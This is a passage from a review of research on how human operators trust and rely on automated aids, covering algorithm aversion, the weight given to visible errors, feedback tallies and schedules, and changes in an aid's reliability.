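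People who believed the AI was more accurate delegated more to it, and so did people with more general trust in automation. The link between belief and delegation was strongest in the grammar task and significantly weaker in the visual task, where people delegated more overall.

Forecasts are more credible when people have a reason to be honest. An operator who has just refused the aid may predict a good score to look consistent. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), participants in a logic task estimated how many errors they had made and had a financial incentive to be accurate. Each additional estimated error raised the odds that they would delegate the task by about half, for example from a 50% chance to 60%. Their estimates were related to their actual errors and did not depend on whether the agent on offer was human or artificial.

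The same method would work for soldier detection if operators also estimated the aid's errors, since someone who admits to 40 errors may still expect the aid to make 50.

If operators expect to beat the aid, researchers would still need to distinguish doubt about the tally from hope of improvement. They could ask operators how many errors they made in the past block and how many they expect to make in the next one. An operator who says "I made 40 errors, but I'll make 15 next time" believes the tally and expects to improve. That hope is relevant only if the photographs that count are still to come. If the experimenters draw them from the block the operator has already completed, improvement cannot change the answers already given.

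Researchers could measure how much accuracy operators would give up to keep their own answers when they expect the aid to make fewer errors. They could ask these operators to choose between their own answers and the aid's under a series of possible tallies for 200 photographs, with the operator's errors fixed at 40 and the aid's falling from 40 to 35, 30 and so on. An operator who switches to the aid at 35 has only a mild preference for self-reliance. One who holds out until the aid makes 10 errors is willing to accept up to about 30 extra errors, so a tally showing 20 errors by the aid will not change their choice.

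Changing the terms of the choice would then help to identify the motive. The table sets out what each explanation predicts.

| Why the operator refuses the aid | Forecast for the next block | Change that should increase reliance |
|---|---|---|
| They doubt the tally | Fewer errors from themselves | Let them check the marked photographs |
| They expect to improve | Fewer errors from themselves | Show them a second tally with no improvement |
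| They want to earn their own reward | Fewer errors from the aid | Let the reward go to somebody else |
| They want to beat the machine | Fewer errors from the aid | Offer another person's answers instead of the machine's |
| They want to stay in control | Fewer errors from the aid | Let them take back control at any time |

Raising the payment for each correct answer would provide a further check. At $5 per answer instead of 50 cents, the student with 40 errors would lose about $5 on average by refusing the detector. Students who knew this but refused because they enjoyed relying on themselves should begin to find that too expensive, while those who still believed they were more accurate should keep using their own answers because they would expect to lose money by using the detector.

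## When errors seen one at a time outweigh the tally

People expected the contrast detector to make only about 14 errors in 200 photographs, yet most students who had worked with it refused to rely on it. One explanation is that their opinion of the detector fell during the task, beginning with an easy photograph in which they saw the soldier at once but the detector reported "absent". On this account, they couldn't imagine how a device built to find people could miss that soldier, and decided it was far worse than they had thought.

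One more error in 200 photographs doesn't justify much change in trust. If a detector makes 21 errors instead of 20, its accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%. A tally also counts an error on an easy photograph the same as one on a hard photograph.

### Which errors the operator notices

Without feedback, operators can recognise an aid's errors only when they are sure of the right answer themselves. Suppose the operator makes 40 errors and the detector makes 20, never on the same photograph. The two will disagree 60 times, and the detector will be right in 40 of those cases. If the operator is certain of the answer in only five of the disagreements, all photographs with a soldier in plain view, they know only that the detector made five blunders. They cannot tell that it was right 40 times when they were wrong. An operator who assumes the detector is wrong whenever the two disagree will count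 60 errors for it and none for themselves.

Researchers tested whether an aid's errors on easy targets are especially damaging, and found that these errors undermined operators' trust in the aid. In one target-detection experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In another, it erred either on difficult trials alone or on both kinds, and the researchers also varied whether it missed targets or raised false alarms. The loss of trust is most harmful if it spreads to difficult targets, because that is where operators need help.

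*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies with students at Cameron University, again using the Fort Sill photographs. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err.

In the second study, students relied on the aid appropriately only if they both received continuous feedback that it was outperforming them and could not see its individual errors.

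This fits the idea that visible errors outweigh the totals, but there is another possible explanation. If students could not see the errors because they could not see any of the aid's answers, they also could not dwell on disagreements with it or try to outperform it. They would have had only the feedback to judge it by. The study shows that hiding the errors helped, but it is weaker evidence that a few blunders on easy photographs caused the harm.

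### How much more a failure counts than a success

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured how single errors by an automated aid affect people's trust in it. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing about famous people as a distraction. On each of 40 trials, they chose which of two pictures they had seen, saw the aid's recommendation, and chose again. They then learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew it was imperfect but not how accurate it was.

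| Participant's first answer | Aid's advice | Participant's final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Wrong advice lowered trust roughly three times as much as right advice raised it. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found the same imbalance with an aid for diagnosing faults in a supervisory control task, where participants' trust and complacency both changed more after failures than after correct recommendations.

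A ratio of about three doesn't show that people overreacted to the aid's errors. Under Bayes' rule, someone who expects the aid to be right 75% of the time should lower their estimate of its accuracy three times as much after an error as they raise it after a correct answer, and the ratio is larger for someone who expects higher accuracy. The comparison is loose, because a trust rating isn't an estimate of accuracy.

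Good aids still earned trust despite this imbalance. If a success raises trust by about 1.5 points and a failure lowers it by about 4, ten trials with a 90%-accurate aid produce a net gain of about 9.5 points, while ten with a 70%-accurate aid produce a net loss of about 1.5. After the last trial, trust averaged 57 in the group whose aid was right 70% of the time, 74 in the 80% group and 82 in the 90% group. Trust may also recover after errors in automated driving. In the experiment reported in *The More You Know* (2019), malfunctions and requests to take over the wheel lowered trust, but it recovered as the car went on driving without errors.

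So the fact that failures affect trust more than successes can't by itself explain why students refused a detector that was right nine times out of ten. But participants in the picture task learned after every trial whether their final answer was right, and could work out from this whether the aid had been right. An operator without that feedback misses most of the successes that should offset the failures, including those that would raise trust most. Right advice raised trust by 1.9 points when participants had first been wrong, compared with 1.2 when they had been right all along.

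The same results only weakly support the idea that operators lose more trust in an aid when it fails where they succeed. When the aid erred and the participant's final answer was wrong, trust fell 5.0 points if their first answer had been right and 4.2 points if it had been wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .07). Trust fell least, by 3.7 points, when participants were right at first and kept their answer, which is the case closest to the operator who spots the soldier and overrules the detector.

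A right first answer, however, does not mean the participant found the trial easy, because someone guessing between two pictures will be right half the time. Participants also rated their confidence before they saw the advice, and those ratings would be a better way to identify the errors that looked inexcusable.

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference between 3.7 and 5.0 points to outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by its result. In both cases the participant was right at first and the aid was wrong, but the aid lost more trust when the final answer was also wrong. They regard this as irrational because the aid made the same mistake in both cases. But the outcome was probably not the only difference, since participants who gave up a right answer to follow the aid may have been less sure of their memory or more trusting of the aid on those trials.

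### Watching an algorithm beat you

The strongest evidence that watching an aid perform can increase disuse comes from research on forecasting. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to act as admissions officers and predict how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information.

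The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made forecasts for 15 students and saw after each forecast how far off it was. Another saw the model's forecasts and the true results, a third did both, and the last did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth paid $1. The model's forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78, and the participants' own forecasts $1.38.

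Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. Seeing their own errors did not significantly discourage participants from relying on their own forecasts, although those errors were about 15% larger than the model's in the group that saw both sets of forecasts. On a scale from 1 to 5, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 in the group that saw no forecasts and 2.63 in the group that saw both sets. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.70 and 2.66 in those same groups.

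This is entrenched disuse, since random assignment determined who saw the model's forecasts. But participants received feedback one forecast at a time, without a tally, so they had to work out for themselves which forecaster was more accurate overall.

Participants may have missed the model's advantage because it was small, so Dietvorst and colleagues used a task where the advantage was large. Participants ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Again, people who had seen the model perform chose it less often than those who had not.

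The results are less secure for participants who saw the model beat them, who made up 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts across all five studies. In the admissions task, they chose the model significantly less often than participants who had not seen it. In the first airline study, which had 410 participants, the difference was not significant (p = .111). Because of this and weaker results in similar earlier studies, the researchers repeated the airline study with 1,036 people and found a significant difference (p = .002). The repeat makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it can't show how widely the effect applies because the same team used the same task.

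In the larger airline study, the researchers asked participants how many ranks they thought each set of forecasts missed by, on average.

| Average error, in ranks | Model | Participant |
|---|---|---|
| Guess by people who saw neither set of forecasts | 5.1 | 8.1 |
| Guess by people who saw both sets | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Actual average in the forecasts people saw | 4.4 | 8.3 |

People who had watched both sets of forecasts estimated their own performance almost exactly but underestimated the model's. Watching the forecasts had made their estimate of the model less accurate. A tally might have prevented this by averaging the results for them.

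Correcting people's beliefs about average performance would not have persuaded everyone to choose the model. Even people who had seen both sets of forecasts judged the model better on average. Among participants who expected the model to make more perfect predictions than they would, 55% of those who had seen it perform chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not. When people were equally confident in the model and the human forecaster, most chose the human, so people must be clearly more confident in the model before most will choose it.

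In another study, 354 participants each chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part in the first experiment. Seeing the model perform also made them less willing to choose it, although they had no forecasts of their own to defend, so pride is not the whole reason. Pride may still contribute, because across the two studies people were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves.

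Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) offer a different reason. In seven experiments, they found that people avoid algorithmic advice partly because they assume, often wrongly, that an algorithm can't learn from its mistakes. Participants in the forecasting studies also rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes. Someone who believes this will expect a machine to repeat an error that a person might learn to avoid.

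The assumption may well be correct for a fixed routine such as the contrast detector. But it favours the human only if the human learns, and the forecasters barely did. In a study where all 206 participants saw both sets of forecasts, their own were off by an average of 29.1 percentiles over 15 forecasts with feedback and 28.6 over the next ten.

Feedback after each photograph reduced disuse in the soldier-detection task, which seems to conflict with these findings. But the comparison groups differed in their experience with the aid. In the forecasting studies, people who had not seen the model perform still had high expectations of it. In the soldier-detection task, even the students without feedback had usually worked through 200 photographs with the detector and could notice its obvious blunders. Feedback mostly added what students would otherwise have missed, including how often they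 themselves were wrong. Both results make sense if experience with an aid lowers trust in it and a fair tally restores some of that trust.

### When an easy error is good evidence

An operator might reply that an error on an easy case is informative because it shows that the aid fails where they would not. This is reasonable, but whether it justifies disuse depends on what the operator can do about such errors. In this invented example, an operator and two detectors judge 100 easy photographs and 100 hard ones.

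| | Errors on easy photographs | Errors on hard photographs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Detector A | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Detector B | 10 | 10 | 20 |

If the operator must accept one complete set of answers, the two detectors are equally good, and both are much better than the operator. The tally already includes Detector B's misses of obvious soldiers, so an operator who sees the total and then rates Detector B lower for those misses is counting them twice.

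If the operator can decide for each photograph whether to use the detector, Detector B is the better aid. An operator who judged the easy photographs themselves and used Detector B for the hard ones would make 12 errors. Dividing the work this way with Detector A would result in at least 20. Detector B's errors on easy photographs are a good reason to ignore it on those photographs, but not on hard ones.

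Operators may make this mistake because they judge the detector as they would a person. If a colleague missed a soldier standing in the open, you would expect them to do even worse with one behind a bush. That is sensible when two people find the same things difficult. But a detector that looks for contrasts might miss a soldier who is obvious to a human and find another whom hardly anyone can see. Before seeing a tally, an operator who has watched the detector miss something obvious has some reason to suspect that it is poor in general. Once the tally shows that it made 20 errors and the operator made 40, there is much less reason to suspect this.

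### Explaining errors or hiding them

Explaining why the aid errs could help operators draw this distinction. For example, they might learn that a detector has trouble with soldiers in shadow and rely on it less only in those photographs. In their third study, Dzindolet and colleagues found that telling students why the aid might err increased their trust in it and their reliance on it, even when the aid was inferior and the students would have done better without it.

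The explanation had a serious drawback, because it encouraged students to rely on a bad aid. They seem to have taken it as an excuse for the aid's errors rather than using it to work out when to follow the aid, perhaps because an error with a known cause looks less like incompetence. In the driving experiment, people who received transparent information before the drive also did not lose trust when the car malfunctioned. This is welcome if the car is safe, but dangerous if the malfunctions are a sign of a more serious problem.

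Operators can learn from an explanation why an aid fails and perhaps where, but they need a tally to learn how often. Operators who receive both should be able to keep relying on a good aid after it errs and still reject a bad one. To test this, researchers could give operators an explanation, a tally, both or neither, with half of each group using an aid that performs better than they do and half using one that performs worse. The combination would be worthwhile if it reduced disuse of the better aid without increasing misuse of the worse one.

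Hiding the aid's individual errors worked in the second soldier-detection study, but outside the laboratory it prevents operators from correcting those errors. With Detector B, an operator who judges the easy photographs makes 12 errors, while one who accepts a complete set of hidden answers makes 20, and the extra eight include missed soldiers in plain view. Hiding the errors also keeps operators from learning which kinds of photograph the detector handles badly, so they would not know where to be careful if they were later allowed to overrule it.

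The trade-off depends on how well operators use what they see. If seeing a few blunders would lead them to reject Detector B altogether, they will make 40 errors, and hiding the blunders prevents 20 of those errors. If they would correct the easy errors and leave the rest alone, hiding the blunders only does harm.

Letting operators make limited corrections may avoid the choice. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up to the forecasting studies, people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A yes-or-no answer about a soldier can't be adjusted slightly, but operators could be allowed to overrule the detector a fixed number of times. If they had ten chances, they could correct most of Detector B's errors on easy photographs and would have only a few left for rejecting its answers on hard ones.

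## When to report errors, in what form and over how many trials

What operators can learn from the results for the same 200 photographs depends a good deal on whether they see those results one at a time, as a running total, as a total at the end or not at all.

### What operators can learn from each schedule

| Schedule | What the operator can learn | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | How often they and the aid disagree | Who was right, except on photographs they find obvious |
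| Right answer after each trial | Who was right on each photograph | The totals, unless they keep count |
| Running tally | Who was right on each photograph, and the totals so far | Whether an early lead will last |
| Tally at the end of the block | The totals | Which photographs each of them got wrong |

When a running tally updates after every photograph, operators can work out the correct answer and whether the aid was right. If an operator answers "absent" and their own error count goes up, there was a soldier in the photograph. If the aid's count goes up instead, the aid was wrong. A designer who wants to hide the aid's individual errors would therefore have to update the tally only every 20 or 50 photographs, or wait until the end.

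Operators who see the right answer after each trial can work out the totals, but only by keeping two counts in their head while judging the next photograph. In the airline study, people who had watched a model's forecasts one at a time overestimated the size of its errors. A running tally gives such people no new information about past trials, but they no longer have to keep count themselves.

By contrast, the end-of-block tally gives operators a reliable count, but it arrives too late to help with that block and can't show them which photographs to leave to the aid. It also can't help them get better at spotting soldiers, as seeing the right answers might.

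### How many trials a tally needs

Suppose an operator is right 80% of the time and an aid 90%, and that their errors are independent, so that the aid is no more likely to fail on a photograph the operator gets wrong than on any other. On 18% of photographs (0.2 × 0.9) only the operator errs, and the aid's lead grows by one. On 8% (0.1 × 0.8) only the aid errs, and its lead shrinks by one. On the other 74% they are both right or both wrong, and the lead stays the same. After n photographs:

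expected lead = 0.1 × n

standard deviation of the lead = 0.5 × √n

The standard deviation measures how much the lead typically differs from its expected value. After 20 photographs, the aid's expected lead is 2 errors, with a standard deviation of 2.2, so chance can easily erase it. After 200, the expected lead is 20 errors, with a standard deviation of only 7.1.

The table gives the chance that the better aid is level with or behind the operator. The last column uses the same two accuracies, but for a case in which some photographs are hard for both the operator and the aid.

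| Photographs in the tally | Independent errors (both wrong on 2%) | Shared hard cases (both wrong on 6%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25.0% | 20.5% |
| 50 | 10.0% | 5.7% |
| 100 | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 200 | 0.28% | 0.03% |

So the better aid fails to come out ahead in about one in four tallies of 20 photographs, and in about three in a thousand tallies of 200. Roughly half of the failures at 20 are ties. In the rest, the operator is ahead, and an accurate record of past trials gives them a reason to refuse the better aid. Short tallies can cause misuse in the same way. If the operator is right 90% of the time instead of the aid, the worse aid will still come out ahead in about 13% of 20-photograph blocks.

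Shared hard cases make the comparison more reliable because a photograph that both the aid and the operator get wrong adds one error to each count. When both err on 6% of the photographs, the aid alone errs on only 4%, so fewer photographs reduce its advantage. If the aid failed only where the operator also failed, the operator could never beat it and would tie with it in only 12% of 20-photograph blocks. A detector that misses soldiers who are obvious to people may instead fail where the operator succeeds. If the two never erred on the same photograph, the aid would fail to outperform the operator 27% of the time after 20 photographs and 0.5% of the time after 200.

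These figures depend heavily on the size of the gap. If the operator were 85% accurate instead of 80%, and errors were independent, the comparison would need about 700 photographs to be as reliable as it was with 200.

A running tally reaches the same totals in the end, but it also shows the operator the chance fluctuations along the way. With independent errors, an operator who is right 80% of the time will be ahead of the 90% aid at some point in about 44% of blocks. When this happens, the operator first takes the lead after about ten photographs on average. An operator who decides then will refuse the better aid because of a handful of photographs, and may take less notice of the tally afterwards. Designers could avoid this by hiding the tally until it covers enough trials to be informative.

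### With and without the right answers

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much people learn about an adviser from being shown the right answers. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. Over the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's original answer, which the student had been unsure about. Students learned the right answer after each conversation. In the second experiment, 128 students did the same without learning the right answers.

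| Chatbot's record over four questions | Adopted its fifth answer, with right answers shown | Adopted its fifth answer, without |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Students who weren't shown the right answers followed a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row as readily as one that had never been wrong. Afterwards, they said that the always-right chatbot had made incorrect statements less often than the always-wrong one, but this did not affect how they answered the fifth question.

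The two experiments took place at different times, so Jones and colleagues ran a third in which they randomly assigned 420 students to see the right answers to the earlier questions or not. They also made it much harder for the chatbot to persuade students on the last question, by having it argue for the wrong answer to a question that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence. Among students who had seen the right answers, 67% gave in to the chatbot with the perfect record and 21% to the one that had always been wrong. Among those who had not, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

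Some students received a single line stating an answer instead of a conversation. This format is closer to what a contrast detector provides. These students followed the hint less often, but the pattern was similar. When the right answers were shown, 25% followed the hint with the perfect record and 6% followed the one that was always wrong. When the right answers were not shown, the figures were 19% and 16%.

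Feedback therefore helped students resist a bad adviser, but it also made them more likely to accept a good adviser's errors. On the last question, where the chatbot was wrong, 67% of students who had seen its perfect record abandoned a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who hadn't. A good record is still a reason to rely on an adviser in general.

A tally would probably have added little here. Four results are easy to remember, and students who saw the right answers rated the chatbot's errors closely in line with its record. Four questions are also enough to tell a chatbot that is always right from one that is always wrong, but not to tell 90% accuracy from 80%. The experiments are strong evidence that people need some information about who was right, but they provide little evidence about how much of it an operator needs to judge a realistic aid.

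### When right answers lead people away from a good rule

In an older experiment, feedback had the opposite effect. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, asked people to judge from three grades on a report card whether a student had made the honours roll. They gave participants a simple rule, to answer "honours" if at least two of the grades were As, which was right 70% of the time. According to the fullest recent account, *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022), most participants departed from the rule and scored lower than they would have by following it. Some did so even after the researchers warned them that most people can't do better than 70% and that those who try do a lot worse. Participants departed from the rule more when they received feedback.

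This may well be a case of entrenched disuse, but a tally didn't entrench it, because the feedback came during the task. The rule also wasn't an automated aid, since participants applied it themselves by counting As. They may have found it easier to dismiss than advice from a machine that seemed to use information they didn't have.

Showing participants the right answers may have done harm by prompting them to look for a better rule. Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues (1989) point out in *Learning to make decisions* that feedback often mixes information about how a task works with information about how well the person is doing. A participant who follows the rule and then learns that a student with two As missed the honours roll knows that the rule failed, and may also wonder whether the third grade matters more than they thought. A rule that is right 70% of the time has an 83% chance of failing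 at least once in the first five cards, so most participants will soon have a reason to question it.

If the failures follow no pattern that participants can find, searching for one only lowers their accuracy. When the rule is right on 70% of cards, someone who overrules it on a random 30% will be right on 70% of the cards where they follow it and 30% of those where they don't, or 58% overall. Participants are less tempted to search when they see only an end-of-block tally, because "the rule was right on 70 cards out of 100" doesn't identify the 30 cards it got wrong.

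This would also explain why the chatbot experiments came out differently. A chatbot that is always right or always wrong leaves no exceptions to explain. But this explanation can't be complete, because the contrast detector made errors too, and feedback after each photograph still reduced disuse. This may be because the students chose once between two complete sets of answers, while participants with the honours rule could experiment on every card.

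### Showing what the aid would have earned

Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, also used an aid that was right 70% of the time and let people decide on every trial whether to use it, but use of the aid rose. Over 40 rounds, 143 students at a German university either predicted whether a share price would rise or fall, or left the prediction to a computer. Each correct prediction paid 50 cents. Students who guessed could expect to be right about half the time and earn €10, while those who always used the computer could expect €14. They all knew how accurate the computer was, and the researchers used test questions to check that they had understood.

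After every round, students saw the right answer (what the price had done), how much they had earned so far, and how much they would have earned so far by always using the computer.

| Rounds | Predictions left to the computer |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | 25.2% |
| 6–10 | 42% |
| 11–15 | 46% |
| Last 20 | 51.1% |
| Last 5 | 51.1% |

Students knew from the start that the computer was right 70% of the time, so not knowing its record can't explain the low figure in the early rounds. Filiz and colleagues think that students began with too much confidence in their own predictions and became less confident as they saw the results. That fits the idea that an operator's own errors matter more in a tally than the aid's. But every student received the feedback, so the experiment can't show how much of the rise came from it and how much, if any, came from students growing tired of predicting.

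The rise, whatever its cause, stopped about halfway through, and students kept making about half the predictions themselves. Bad luck explains little of this persistent disuse, because a student who guessed in all 40 rounds would have less than a 1% chance of matching a computer that was right in 28 of them. Five students had some justification, since they consistently worked out the expected price from the information provided. This should have made them as accurate as the computer, though it took a great deal of arithmetic.

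The tally may have had less effect because it compared the computer's earnings with the student's total earnings, which included the rounds the student had left to the computer. A student who guessed in all of the first 20 rounds could expect to earn €5 and to see that the computer would have earned €7. A student who guessed in only half of them could expect to earn €6. The more often students used the computer, the less the tally showed how bad their own guesses were. Separate counts would have been clearer, such as "you were right in 5 of the 10 rounds you predicted, and the computer would have been right in 7 of them".

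The lack of a running comparison may explain how the participants with the honours rule behaved, since both groups had an aid with the same accuracy, a fresh choice each time and regular feedback. But the two experiments also differ in the task, the payment and 35 years of familiarity with computers, so they give a reason to test the idea but little evidence for it.

### Separate results for easy and hard cases

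A single pair of totals can also hide the cases in which an operator needs help. Liang and colleagues studied this with an algorithm that was right 70% of the time, and they told participants so. In one version of their first experiment, 55 students classified mammograms as cancerous or normal. In another, 32 students judged whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right. The algorithm was equally accurate on easy and hard images. In later experiments, students had to request its recommendation and wait a second for it.

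Students received summary feedback on their own performance. Across the experiments, they tended to ignore the algorithm for easy images and rely on it for hard ones, which was the best strategy. The typical student was right on about 95% of the easy images and 52% of the hard ones.

With equal numbers of each kind of image, that student would be right 73.5% of the time overall. A single tally would put them ahead of the algorithm and suggest that they didn't need it, but using it only on the hard images would raise their score to 82.5%. Separate tallies for each kind of image would make this clear, as long as the operator can tell which kind they are looking at. However, each tally would cover fewer trials, so luck would affect it more.

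The experiments don't isolate the effect of showing people their score beside the algorithm's. One group in *Adapting to the algorithm* saw this comparison at the end of each block, but it also received a description of maximisation, the strategy of always choosing the option more likely to be right. Either could have caused any difference between this group and the others. Liang and colleagues also found that more opportunities to learn about the algorithm led students to experiment and check its recommendations as well as to rely on it more. The same behaviour may have reduced participants' accuracy in the honours task, but it is useful when the aid is better than the person on only some cases.

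### A graph of past performance

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tested a display much like a running tally. Participants answered 20 questions about which of two meals would be better for a person with type 2 diabetes. They answered each question first alone, then after seeing an AI's choice, and then after seeing one of six kinds of additional support. For 18 of the 108 participants, the support was a graph comparing their record on past questions with the AI's.

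The researchers measured how much more people followed the AI when it was right than when it was wrong. After participants saw the graph, this difference fell slightly and their accuracy improved, but neither change was statistically significant (p = .092 for accuracy). Chen and colleagues suggest that participants needed more guidance on what the graph meant for each decision. A record of past results does not show whether the AI is right about a particular meal, so it's not surprising that the graph didn't help people tell the AI's good suggestions from its bad ones. The graph could still have helped them decide whether to rely on the AI in general.

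The record was also short, at 20 questions. The counts for all six groups imply that the AI was right on about 78% of questions and participants working alone on about 65%. Both were wrong on 13%, compared with about 8% if their errors were independent, so some questions were hard for both. At these rates, the AI would still be tied or behind about 32% of the time after 10 questions and 20% of the time after all 20. For much of the task, many participants would therefore have seen a graph that gave them no reason to prefer the AI. Because the record was short and the group had only 18 people, the result is weak evidence against tallies based on longer records.

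### Changing only the schedule

None of these experiments varied the feedback schedule while keeping the information the same. The chatbot experiments compared showing the right answers with not showing them, and every student in the share-price experiment saw the same display. The soldier-detection experiments come closer, because students received feedback after each trial, at the end or both. But those who received it after each trial could also learn which photographs they and the detector had got wrong.

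In a two-choice task, researchers could test whether it helps to count errors for people by giving one group the right answer after each photograph and another group a running tally of errors. Both groups could work out the same facts, so if the second group relied more on an aid that was more accurate than they were, the most likely reason would be that they didn't have to keep count.

Researchers could test timing by showing everyone the same marked photographs and the same final totals before the choice. One group would see each photograph marked right after judging it, and the other would see them all marked at the end. If blunders do more damage when operators see them during the task, the second group should show less disuse. As in the proposed test of explanations, half of each group should work with an aid that performs worse than they do.

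Such a test would need about 170 operators with the better aid on each schedule to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in disuse from 55% to 40%.

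## When the aid changes or the average misleads

A long tally reduces the effect of luck, but it is a good guide only if future trials resemble the past ones. An aid may improve after a software update or get worse when the weather changes, and an operator may move from a place with few foggy images to one with many. Even an accurate count of past errors can then lead the operator to the wrong choice.

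### How a running total lags

Suppose an operator is right 80% of the time. An aid is right on 60% of the first 300 trials and on 95% of the trials after that, so the operator should switch to it at trial 301. At that point, the running total shows 180 correct answers out of 300. After n more trials, it will on average show:

aid's total accuracy = (180 + 0.95 × n) ÷ (300 + n)

This reaches 80% when n is 400. An operator who relies on the total will refuse the better aid for 400 trials and make about 80 errors, whereas the aid would have made 20.

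The delay depends on the length of the old record and on how far the improved aid is ahead of the operator:

delay = old trials × (operator's accuracy − aid's old accuracy) ÷ (aid's new accuracy − operator's accuracy)

If the aid had performed poorly for 3,000 trials, the cumulative total would take another 4,000 to catch up. If the aid had improved only to 85%, it would take 1,200 trials to outweigh the original 300.

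A running total hides a decline in the same way. If an aid is right on 90% of 300 trials and then on 60% of the next 100, its total is 82.5%, still above the operator's 80%. The total takes another 50 trials to fall to the operator's level. By then, an operator who followed the aid will have made about 60 errors since the decline began, twice as many as they would have made alone.

### Counting only recent trials

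One remedy is to score both the operator and the aid on only their last 50 or 100 trials. When the aid in the first example improves, its score over this window reaches 80% once trials since the improvement make up four-sevenths of the window, however long the old record was. But luck affects scores more when the window is short. The last column of the table shows how far the measured lead of a steady 90% aid over an 80% operator typically strays from the true 10 percentage points, if their errors are independent.

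| Trials counted | Delay before the improved aid reaches 80% | Typical chance error in a 10-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| Last 20 | 12 trials | 11 points |
| Last 50 | 29 trials | 7 points |
| Last 100 | 58 trials | 5 points |
| Last 200 | 115 trials | 3.5 points |
| All 700 | 400 trials | 2 points |

An operator who repeatedly checks a short window also has many chances to be misled. At these accuracies, over 1,000 trials, the better aid has an 88% chance of being tied or behind in at least one of the 20 separate 50-trial windows. With 100-trial windows, the chance is about 25%.

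The right window length therefore depends on how often the aid changes. For an operator who judges 200 images a day, a 200-trial window would show the improvement in just over half a day, which is quick enough if the aid changes every few months. If its accuracy changes every 100 trials, any window short enough to track the changes will be very noisy. When designers know the aid has changed, as after a software update, they can restart the count.

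### How operators weigh recent results

People who see the result of each trial already give extra weight to recent results. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with an automated aid. After each ship, students learned the right answer and estimated the probability that the aid would be right about the next one. In most conditions, the aid's accuracy changed without warning.

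The researchers compared several models of how students revised their estimates. One was the delta rule, in which each result moves the estimate part of the way towards 1 if the aid was right, or towards 0 if it was wrong:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (result − old estimate)

The best model overall used two delta rules. In this model, a person keeps a slow estimate and a fast one, and reports the slow one unless the two differ by more than a threshold, in which case they report the fast one. In one condition, the average learning rates were 0.03 for the slow estimate and 0.38 for the fast one, and the average threshold was 35 percentage points. A person with these values who started with both estimates at 90% would report about 87% after one error by the aid and about 35% after a second error in a row.

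Among students for whom one model clearly fit best, that model gave every past trial equal weight, as a running total does, for at most 9% in any condition. A model with no updating fit best for between 7% and 47%, depending on the condition, so these students seemed not to learn at all.

Operators' own estimates can therefore overreact to a couple of errors, while a running total can barely move after a real change. In the first example, a slow estimate with a learning rate of 0.03 would pass 80% about 28 trials after the aid improved, when the running total was still 63%. An operator who was about to switch might then defer to the total and keep refusing the aid. This would be entrenched disuse, because the operator would have relied on the aid if the total had not been shown. This is a prediction from the model, not an observed result.

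But operators can also be slow to regain trust in an aid after it improves. *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) describes two of the ship experiments. In one, the aid was correct on 90% of the first 40 ships, then on 30%, 50% or 70% of the next 40, depending on the group, and then on 90% of the last 80. The less accurate period caused a lasting drop in students' estimates of the aid's accuracy, even though they saw the right answer after every ship.

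A running total would have had the same fault. In the group with the largest drop, it would have ended at 75%, while a count of the last 40 ships would have shown 90%. Still, some lasting caution is reasonable, since an aid that has failed once without warning may do so again. The recent count eventually leaves out that failure, which is a reason to show the running total beside it.

Correcting users' estimates of an aid's reliability might not fully restore their reliance on it either. Students accepted the aid's advice more when they thought it was more reliable than their own classification, but after a period of low reliability, their acceptance diverged from their estimates.

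### Trust in an improving aid

Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, found that trust in an aid can fall even as the aid improves. In their first experiment, 98 people judged whether blue or orange was the majority colour in images of coloured squares split 51 to 49. On each trial, they saw the aid's recommendation, viewed the image for 1.2 seconds, and answered. Over 300 trials, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for 53 participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the other 45. Participants knew that the aid's accuracy might vary but never learned whether an answer was right.

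Trust in the worsening aid fell after a delay. Trust in the improving aid fell too, and did not recover in the last 50 trials, when the aid was always right.

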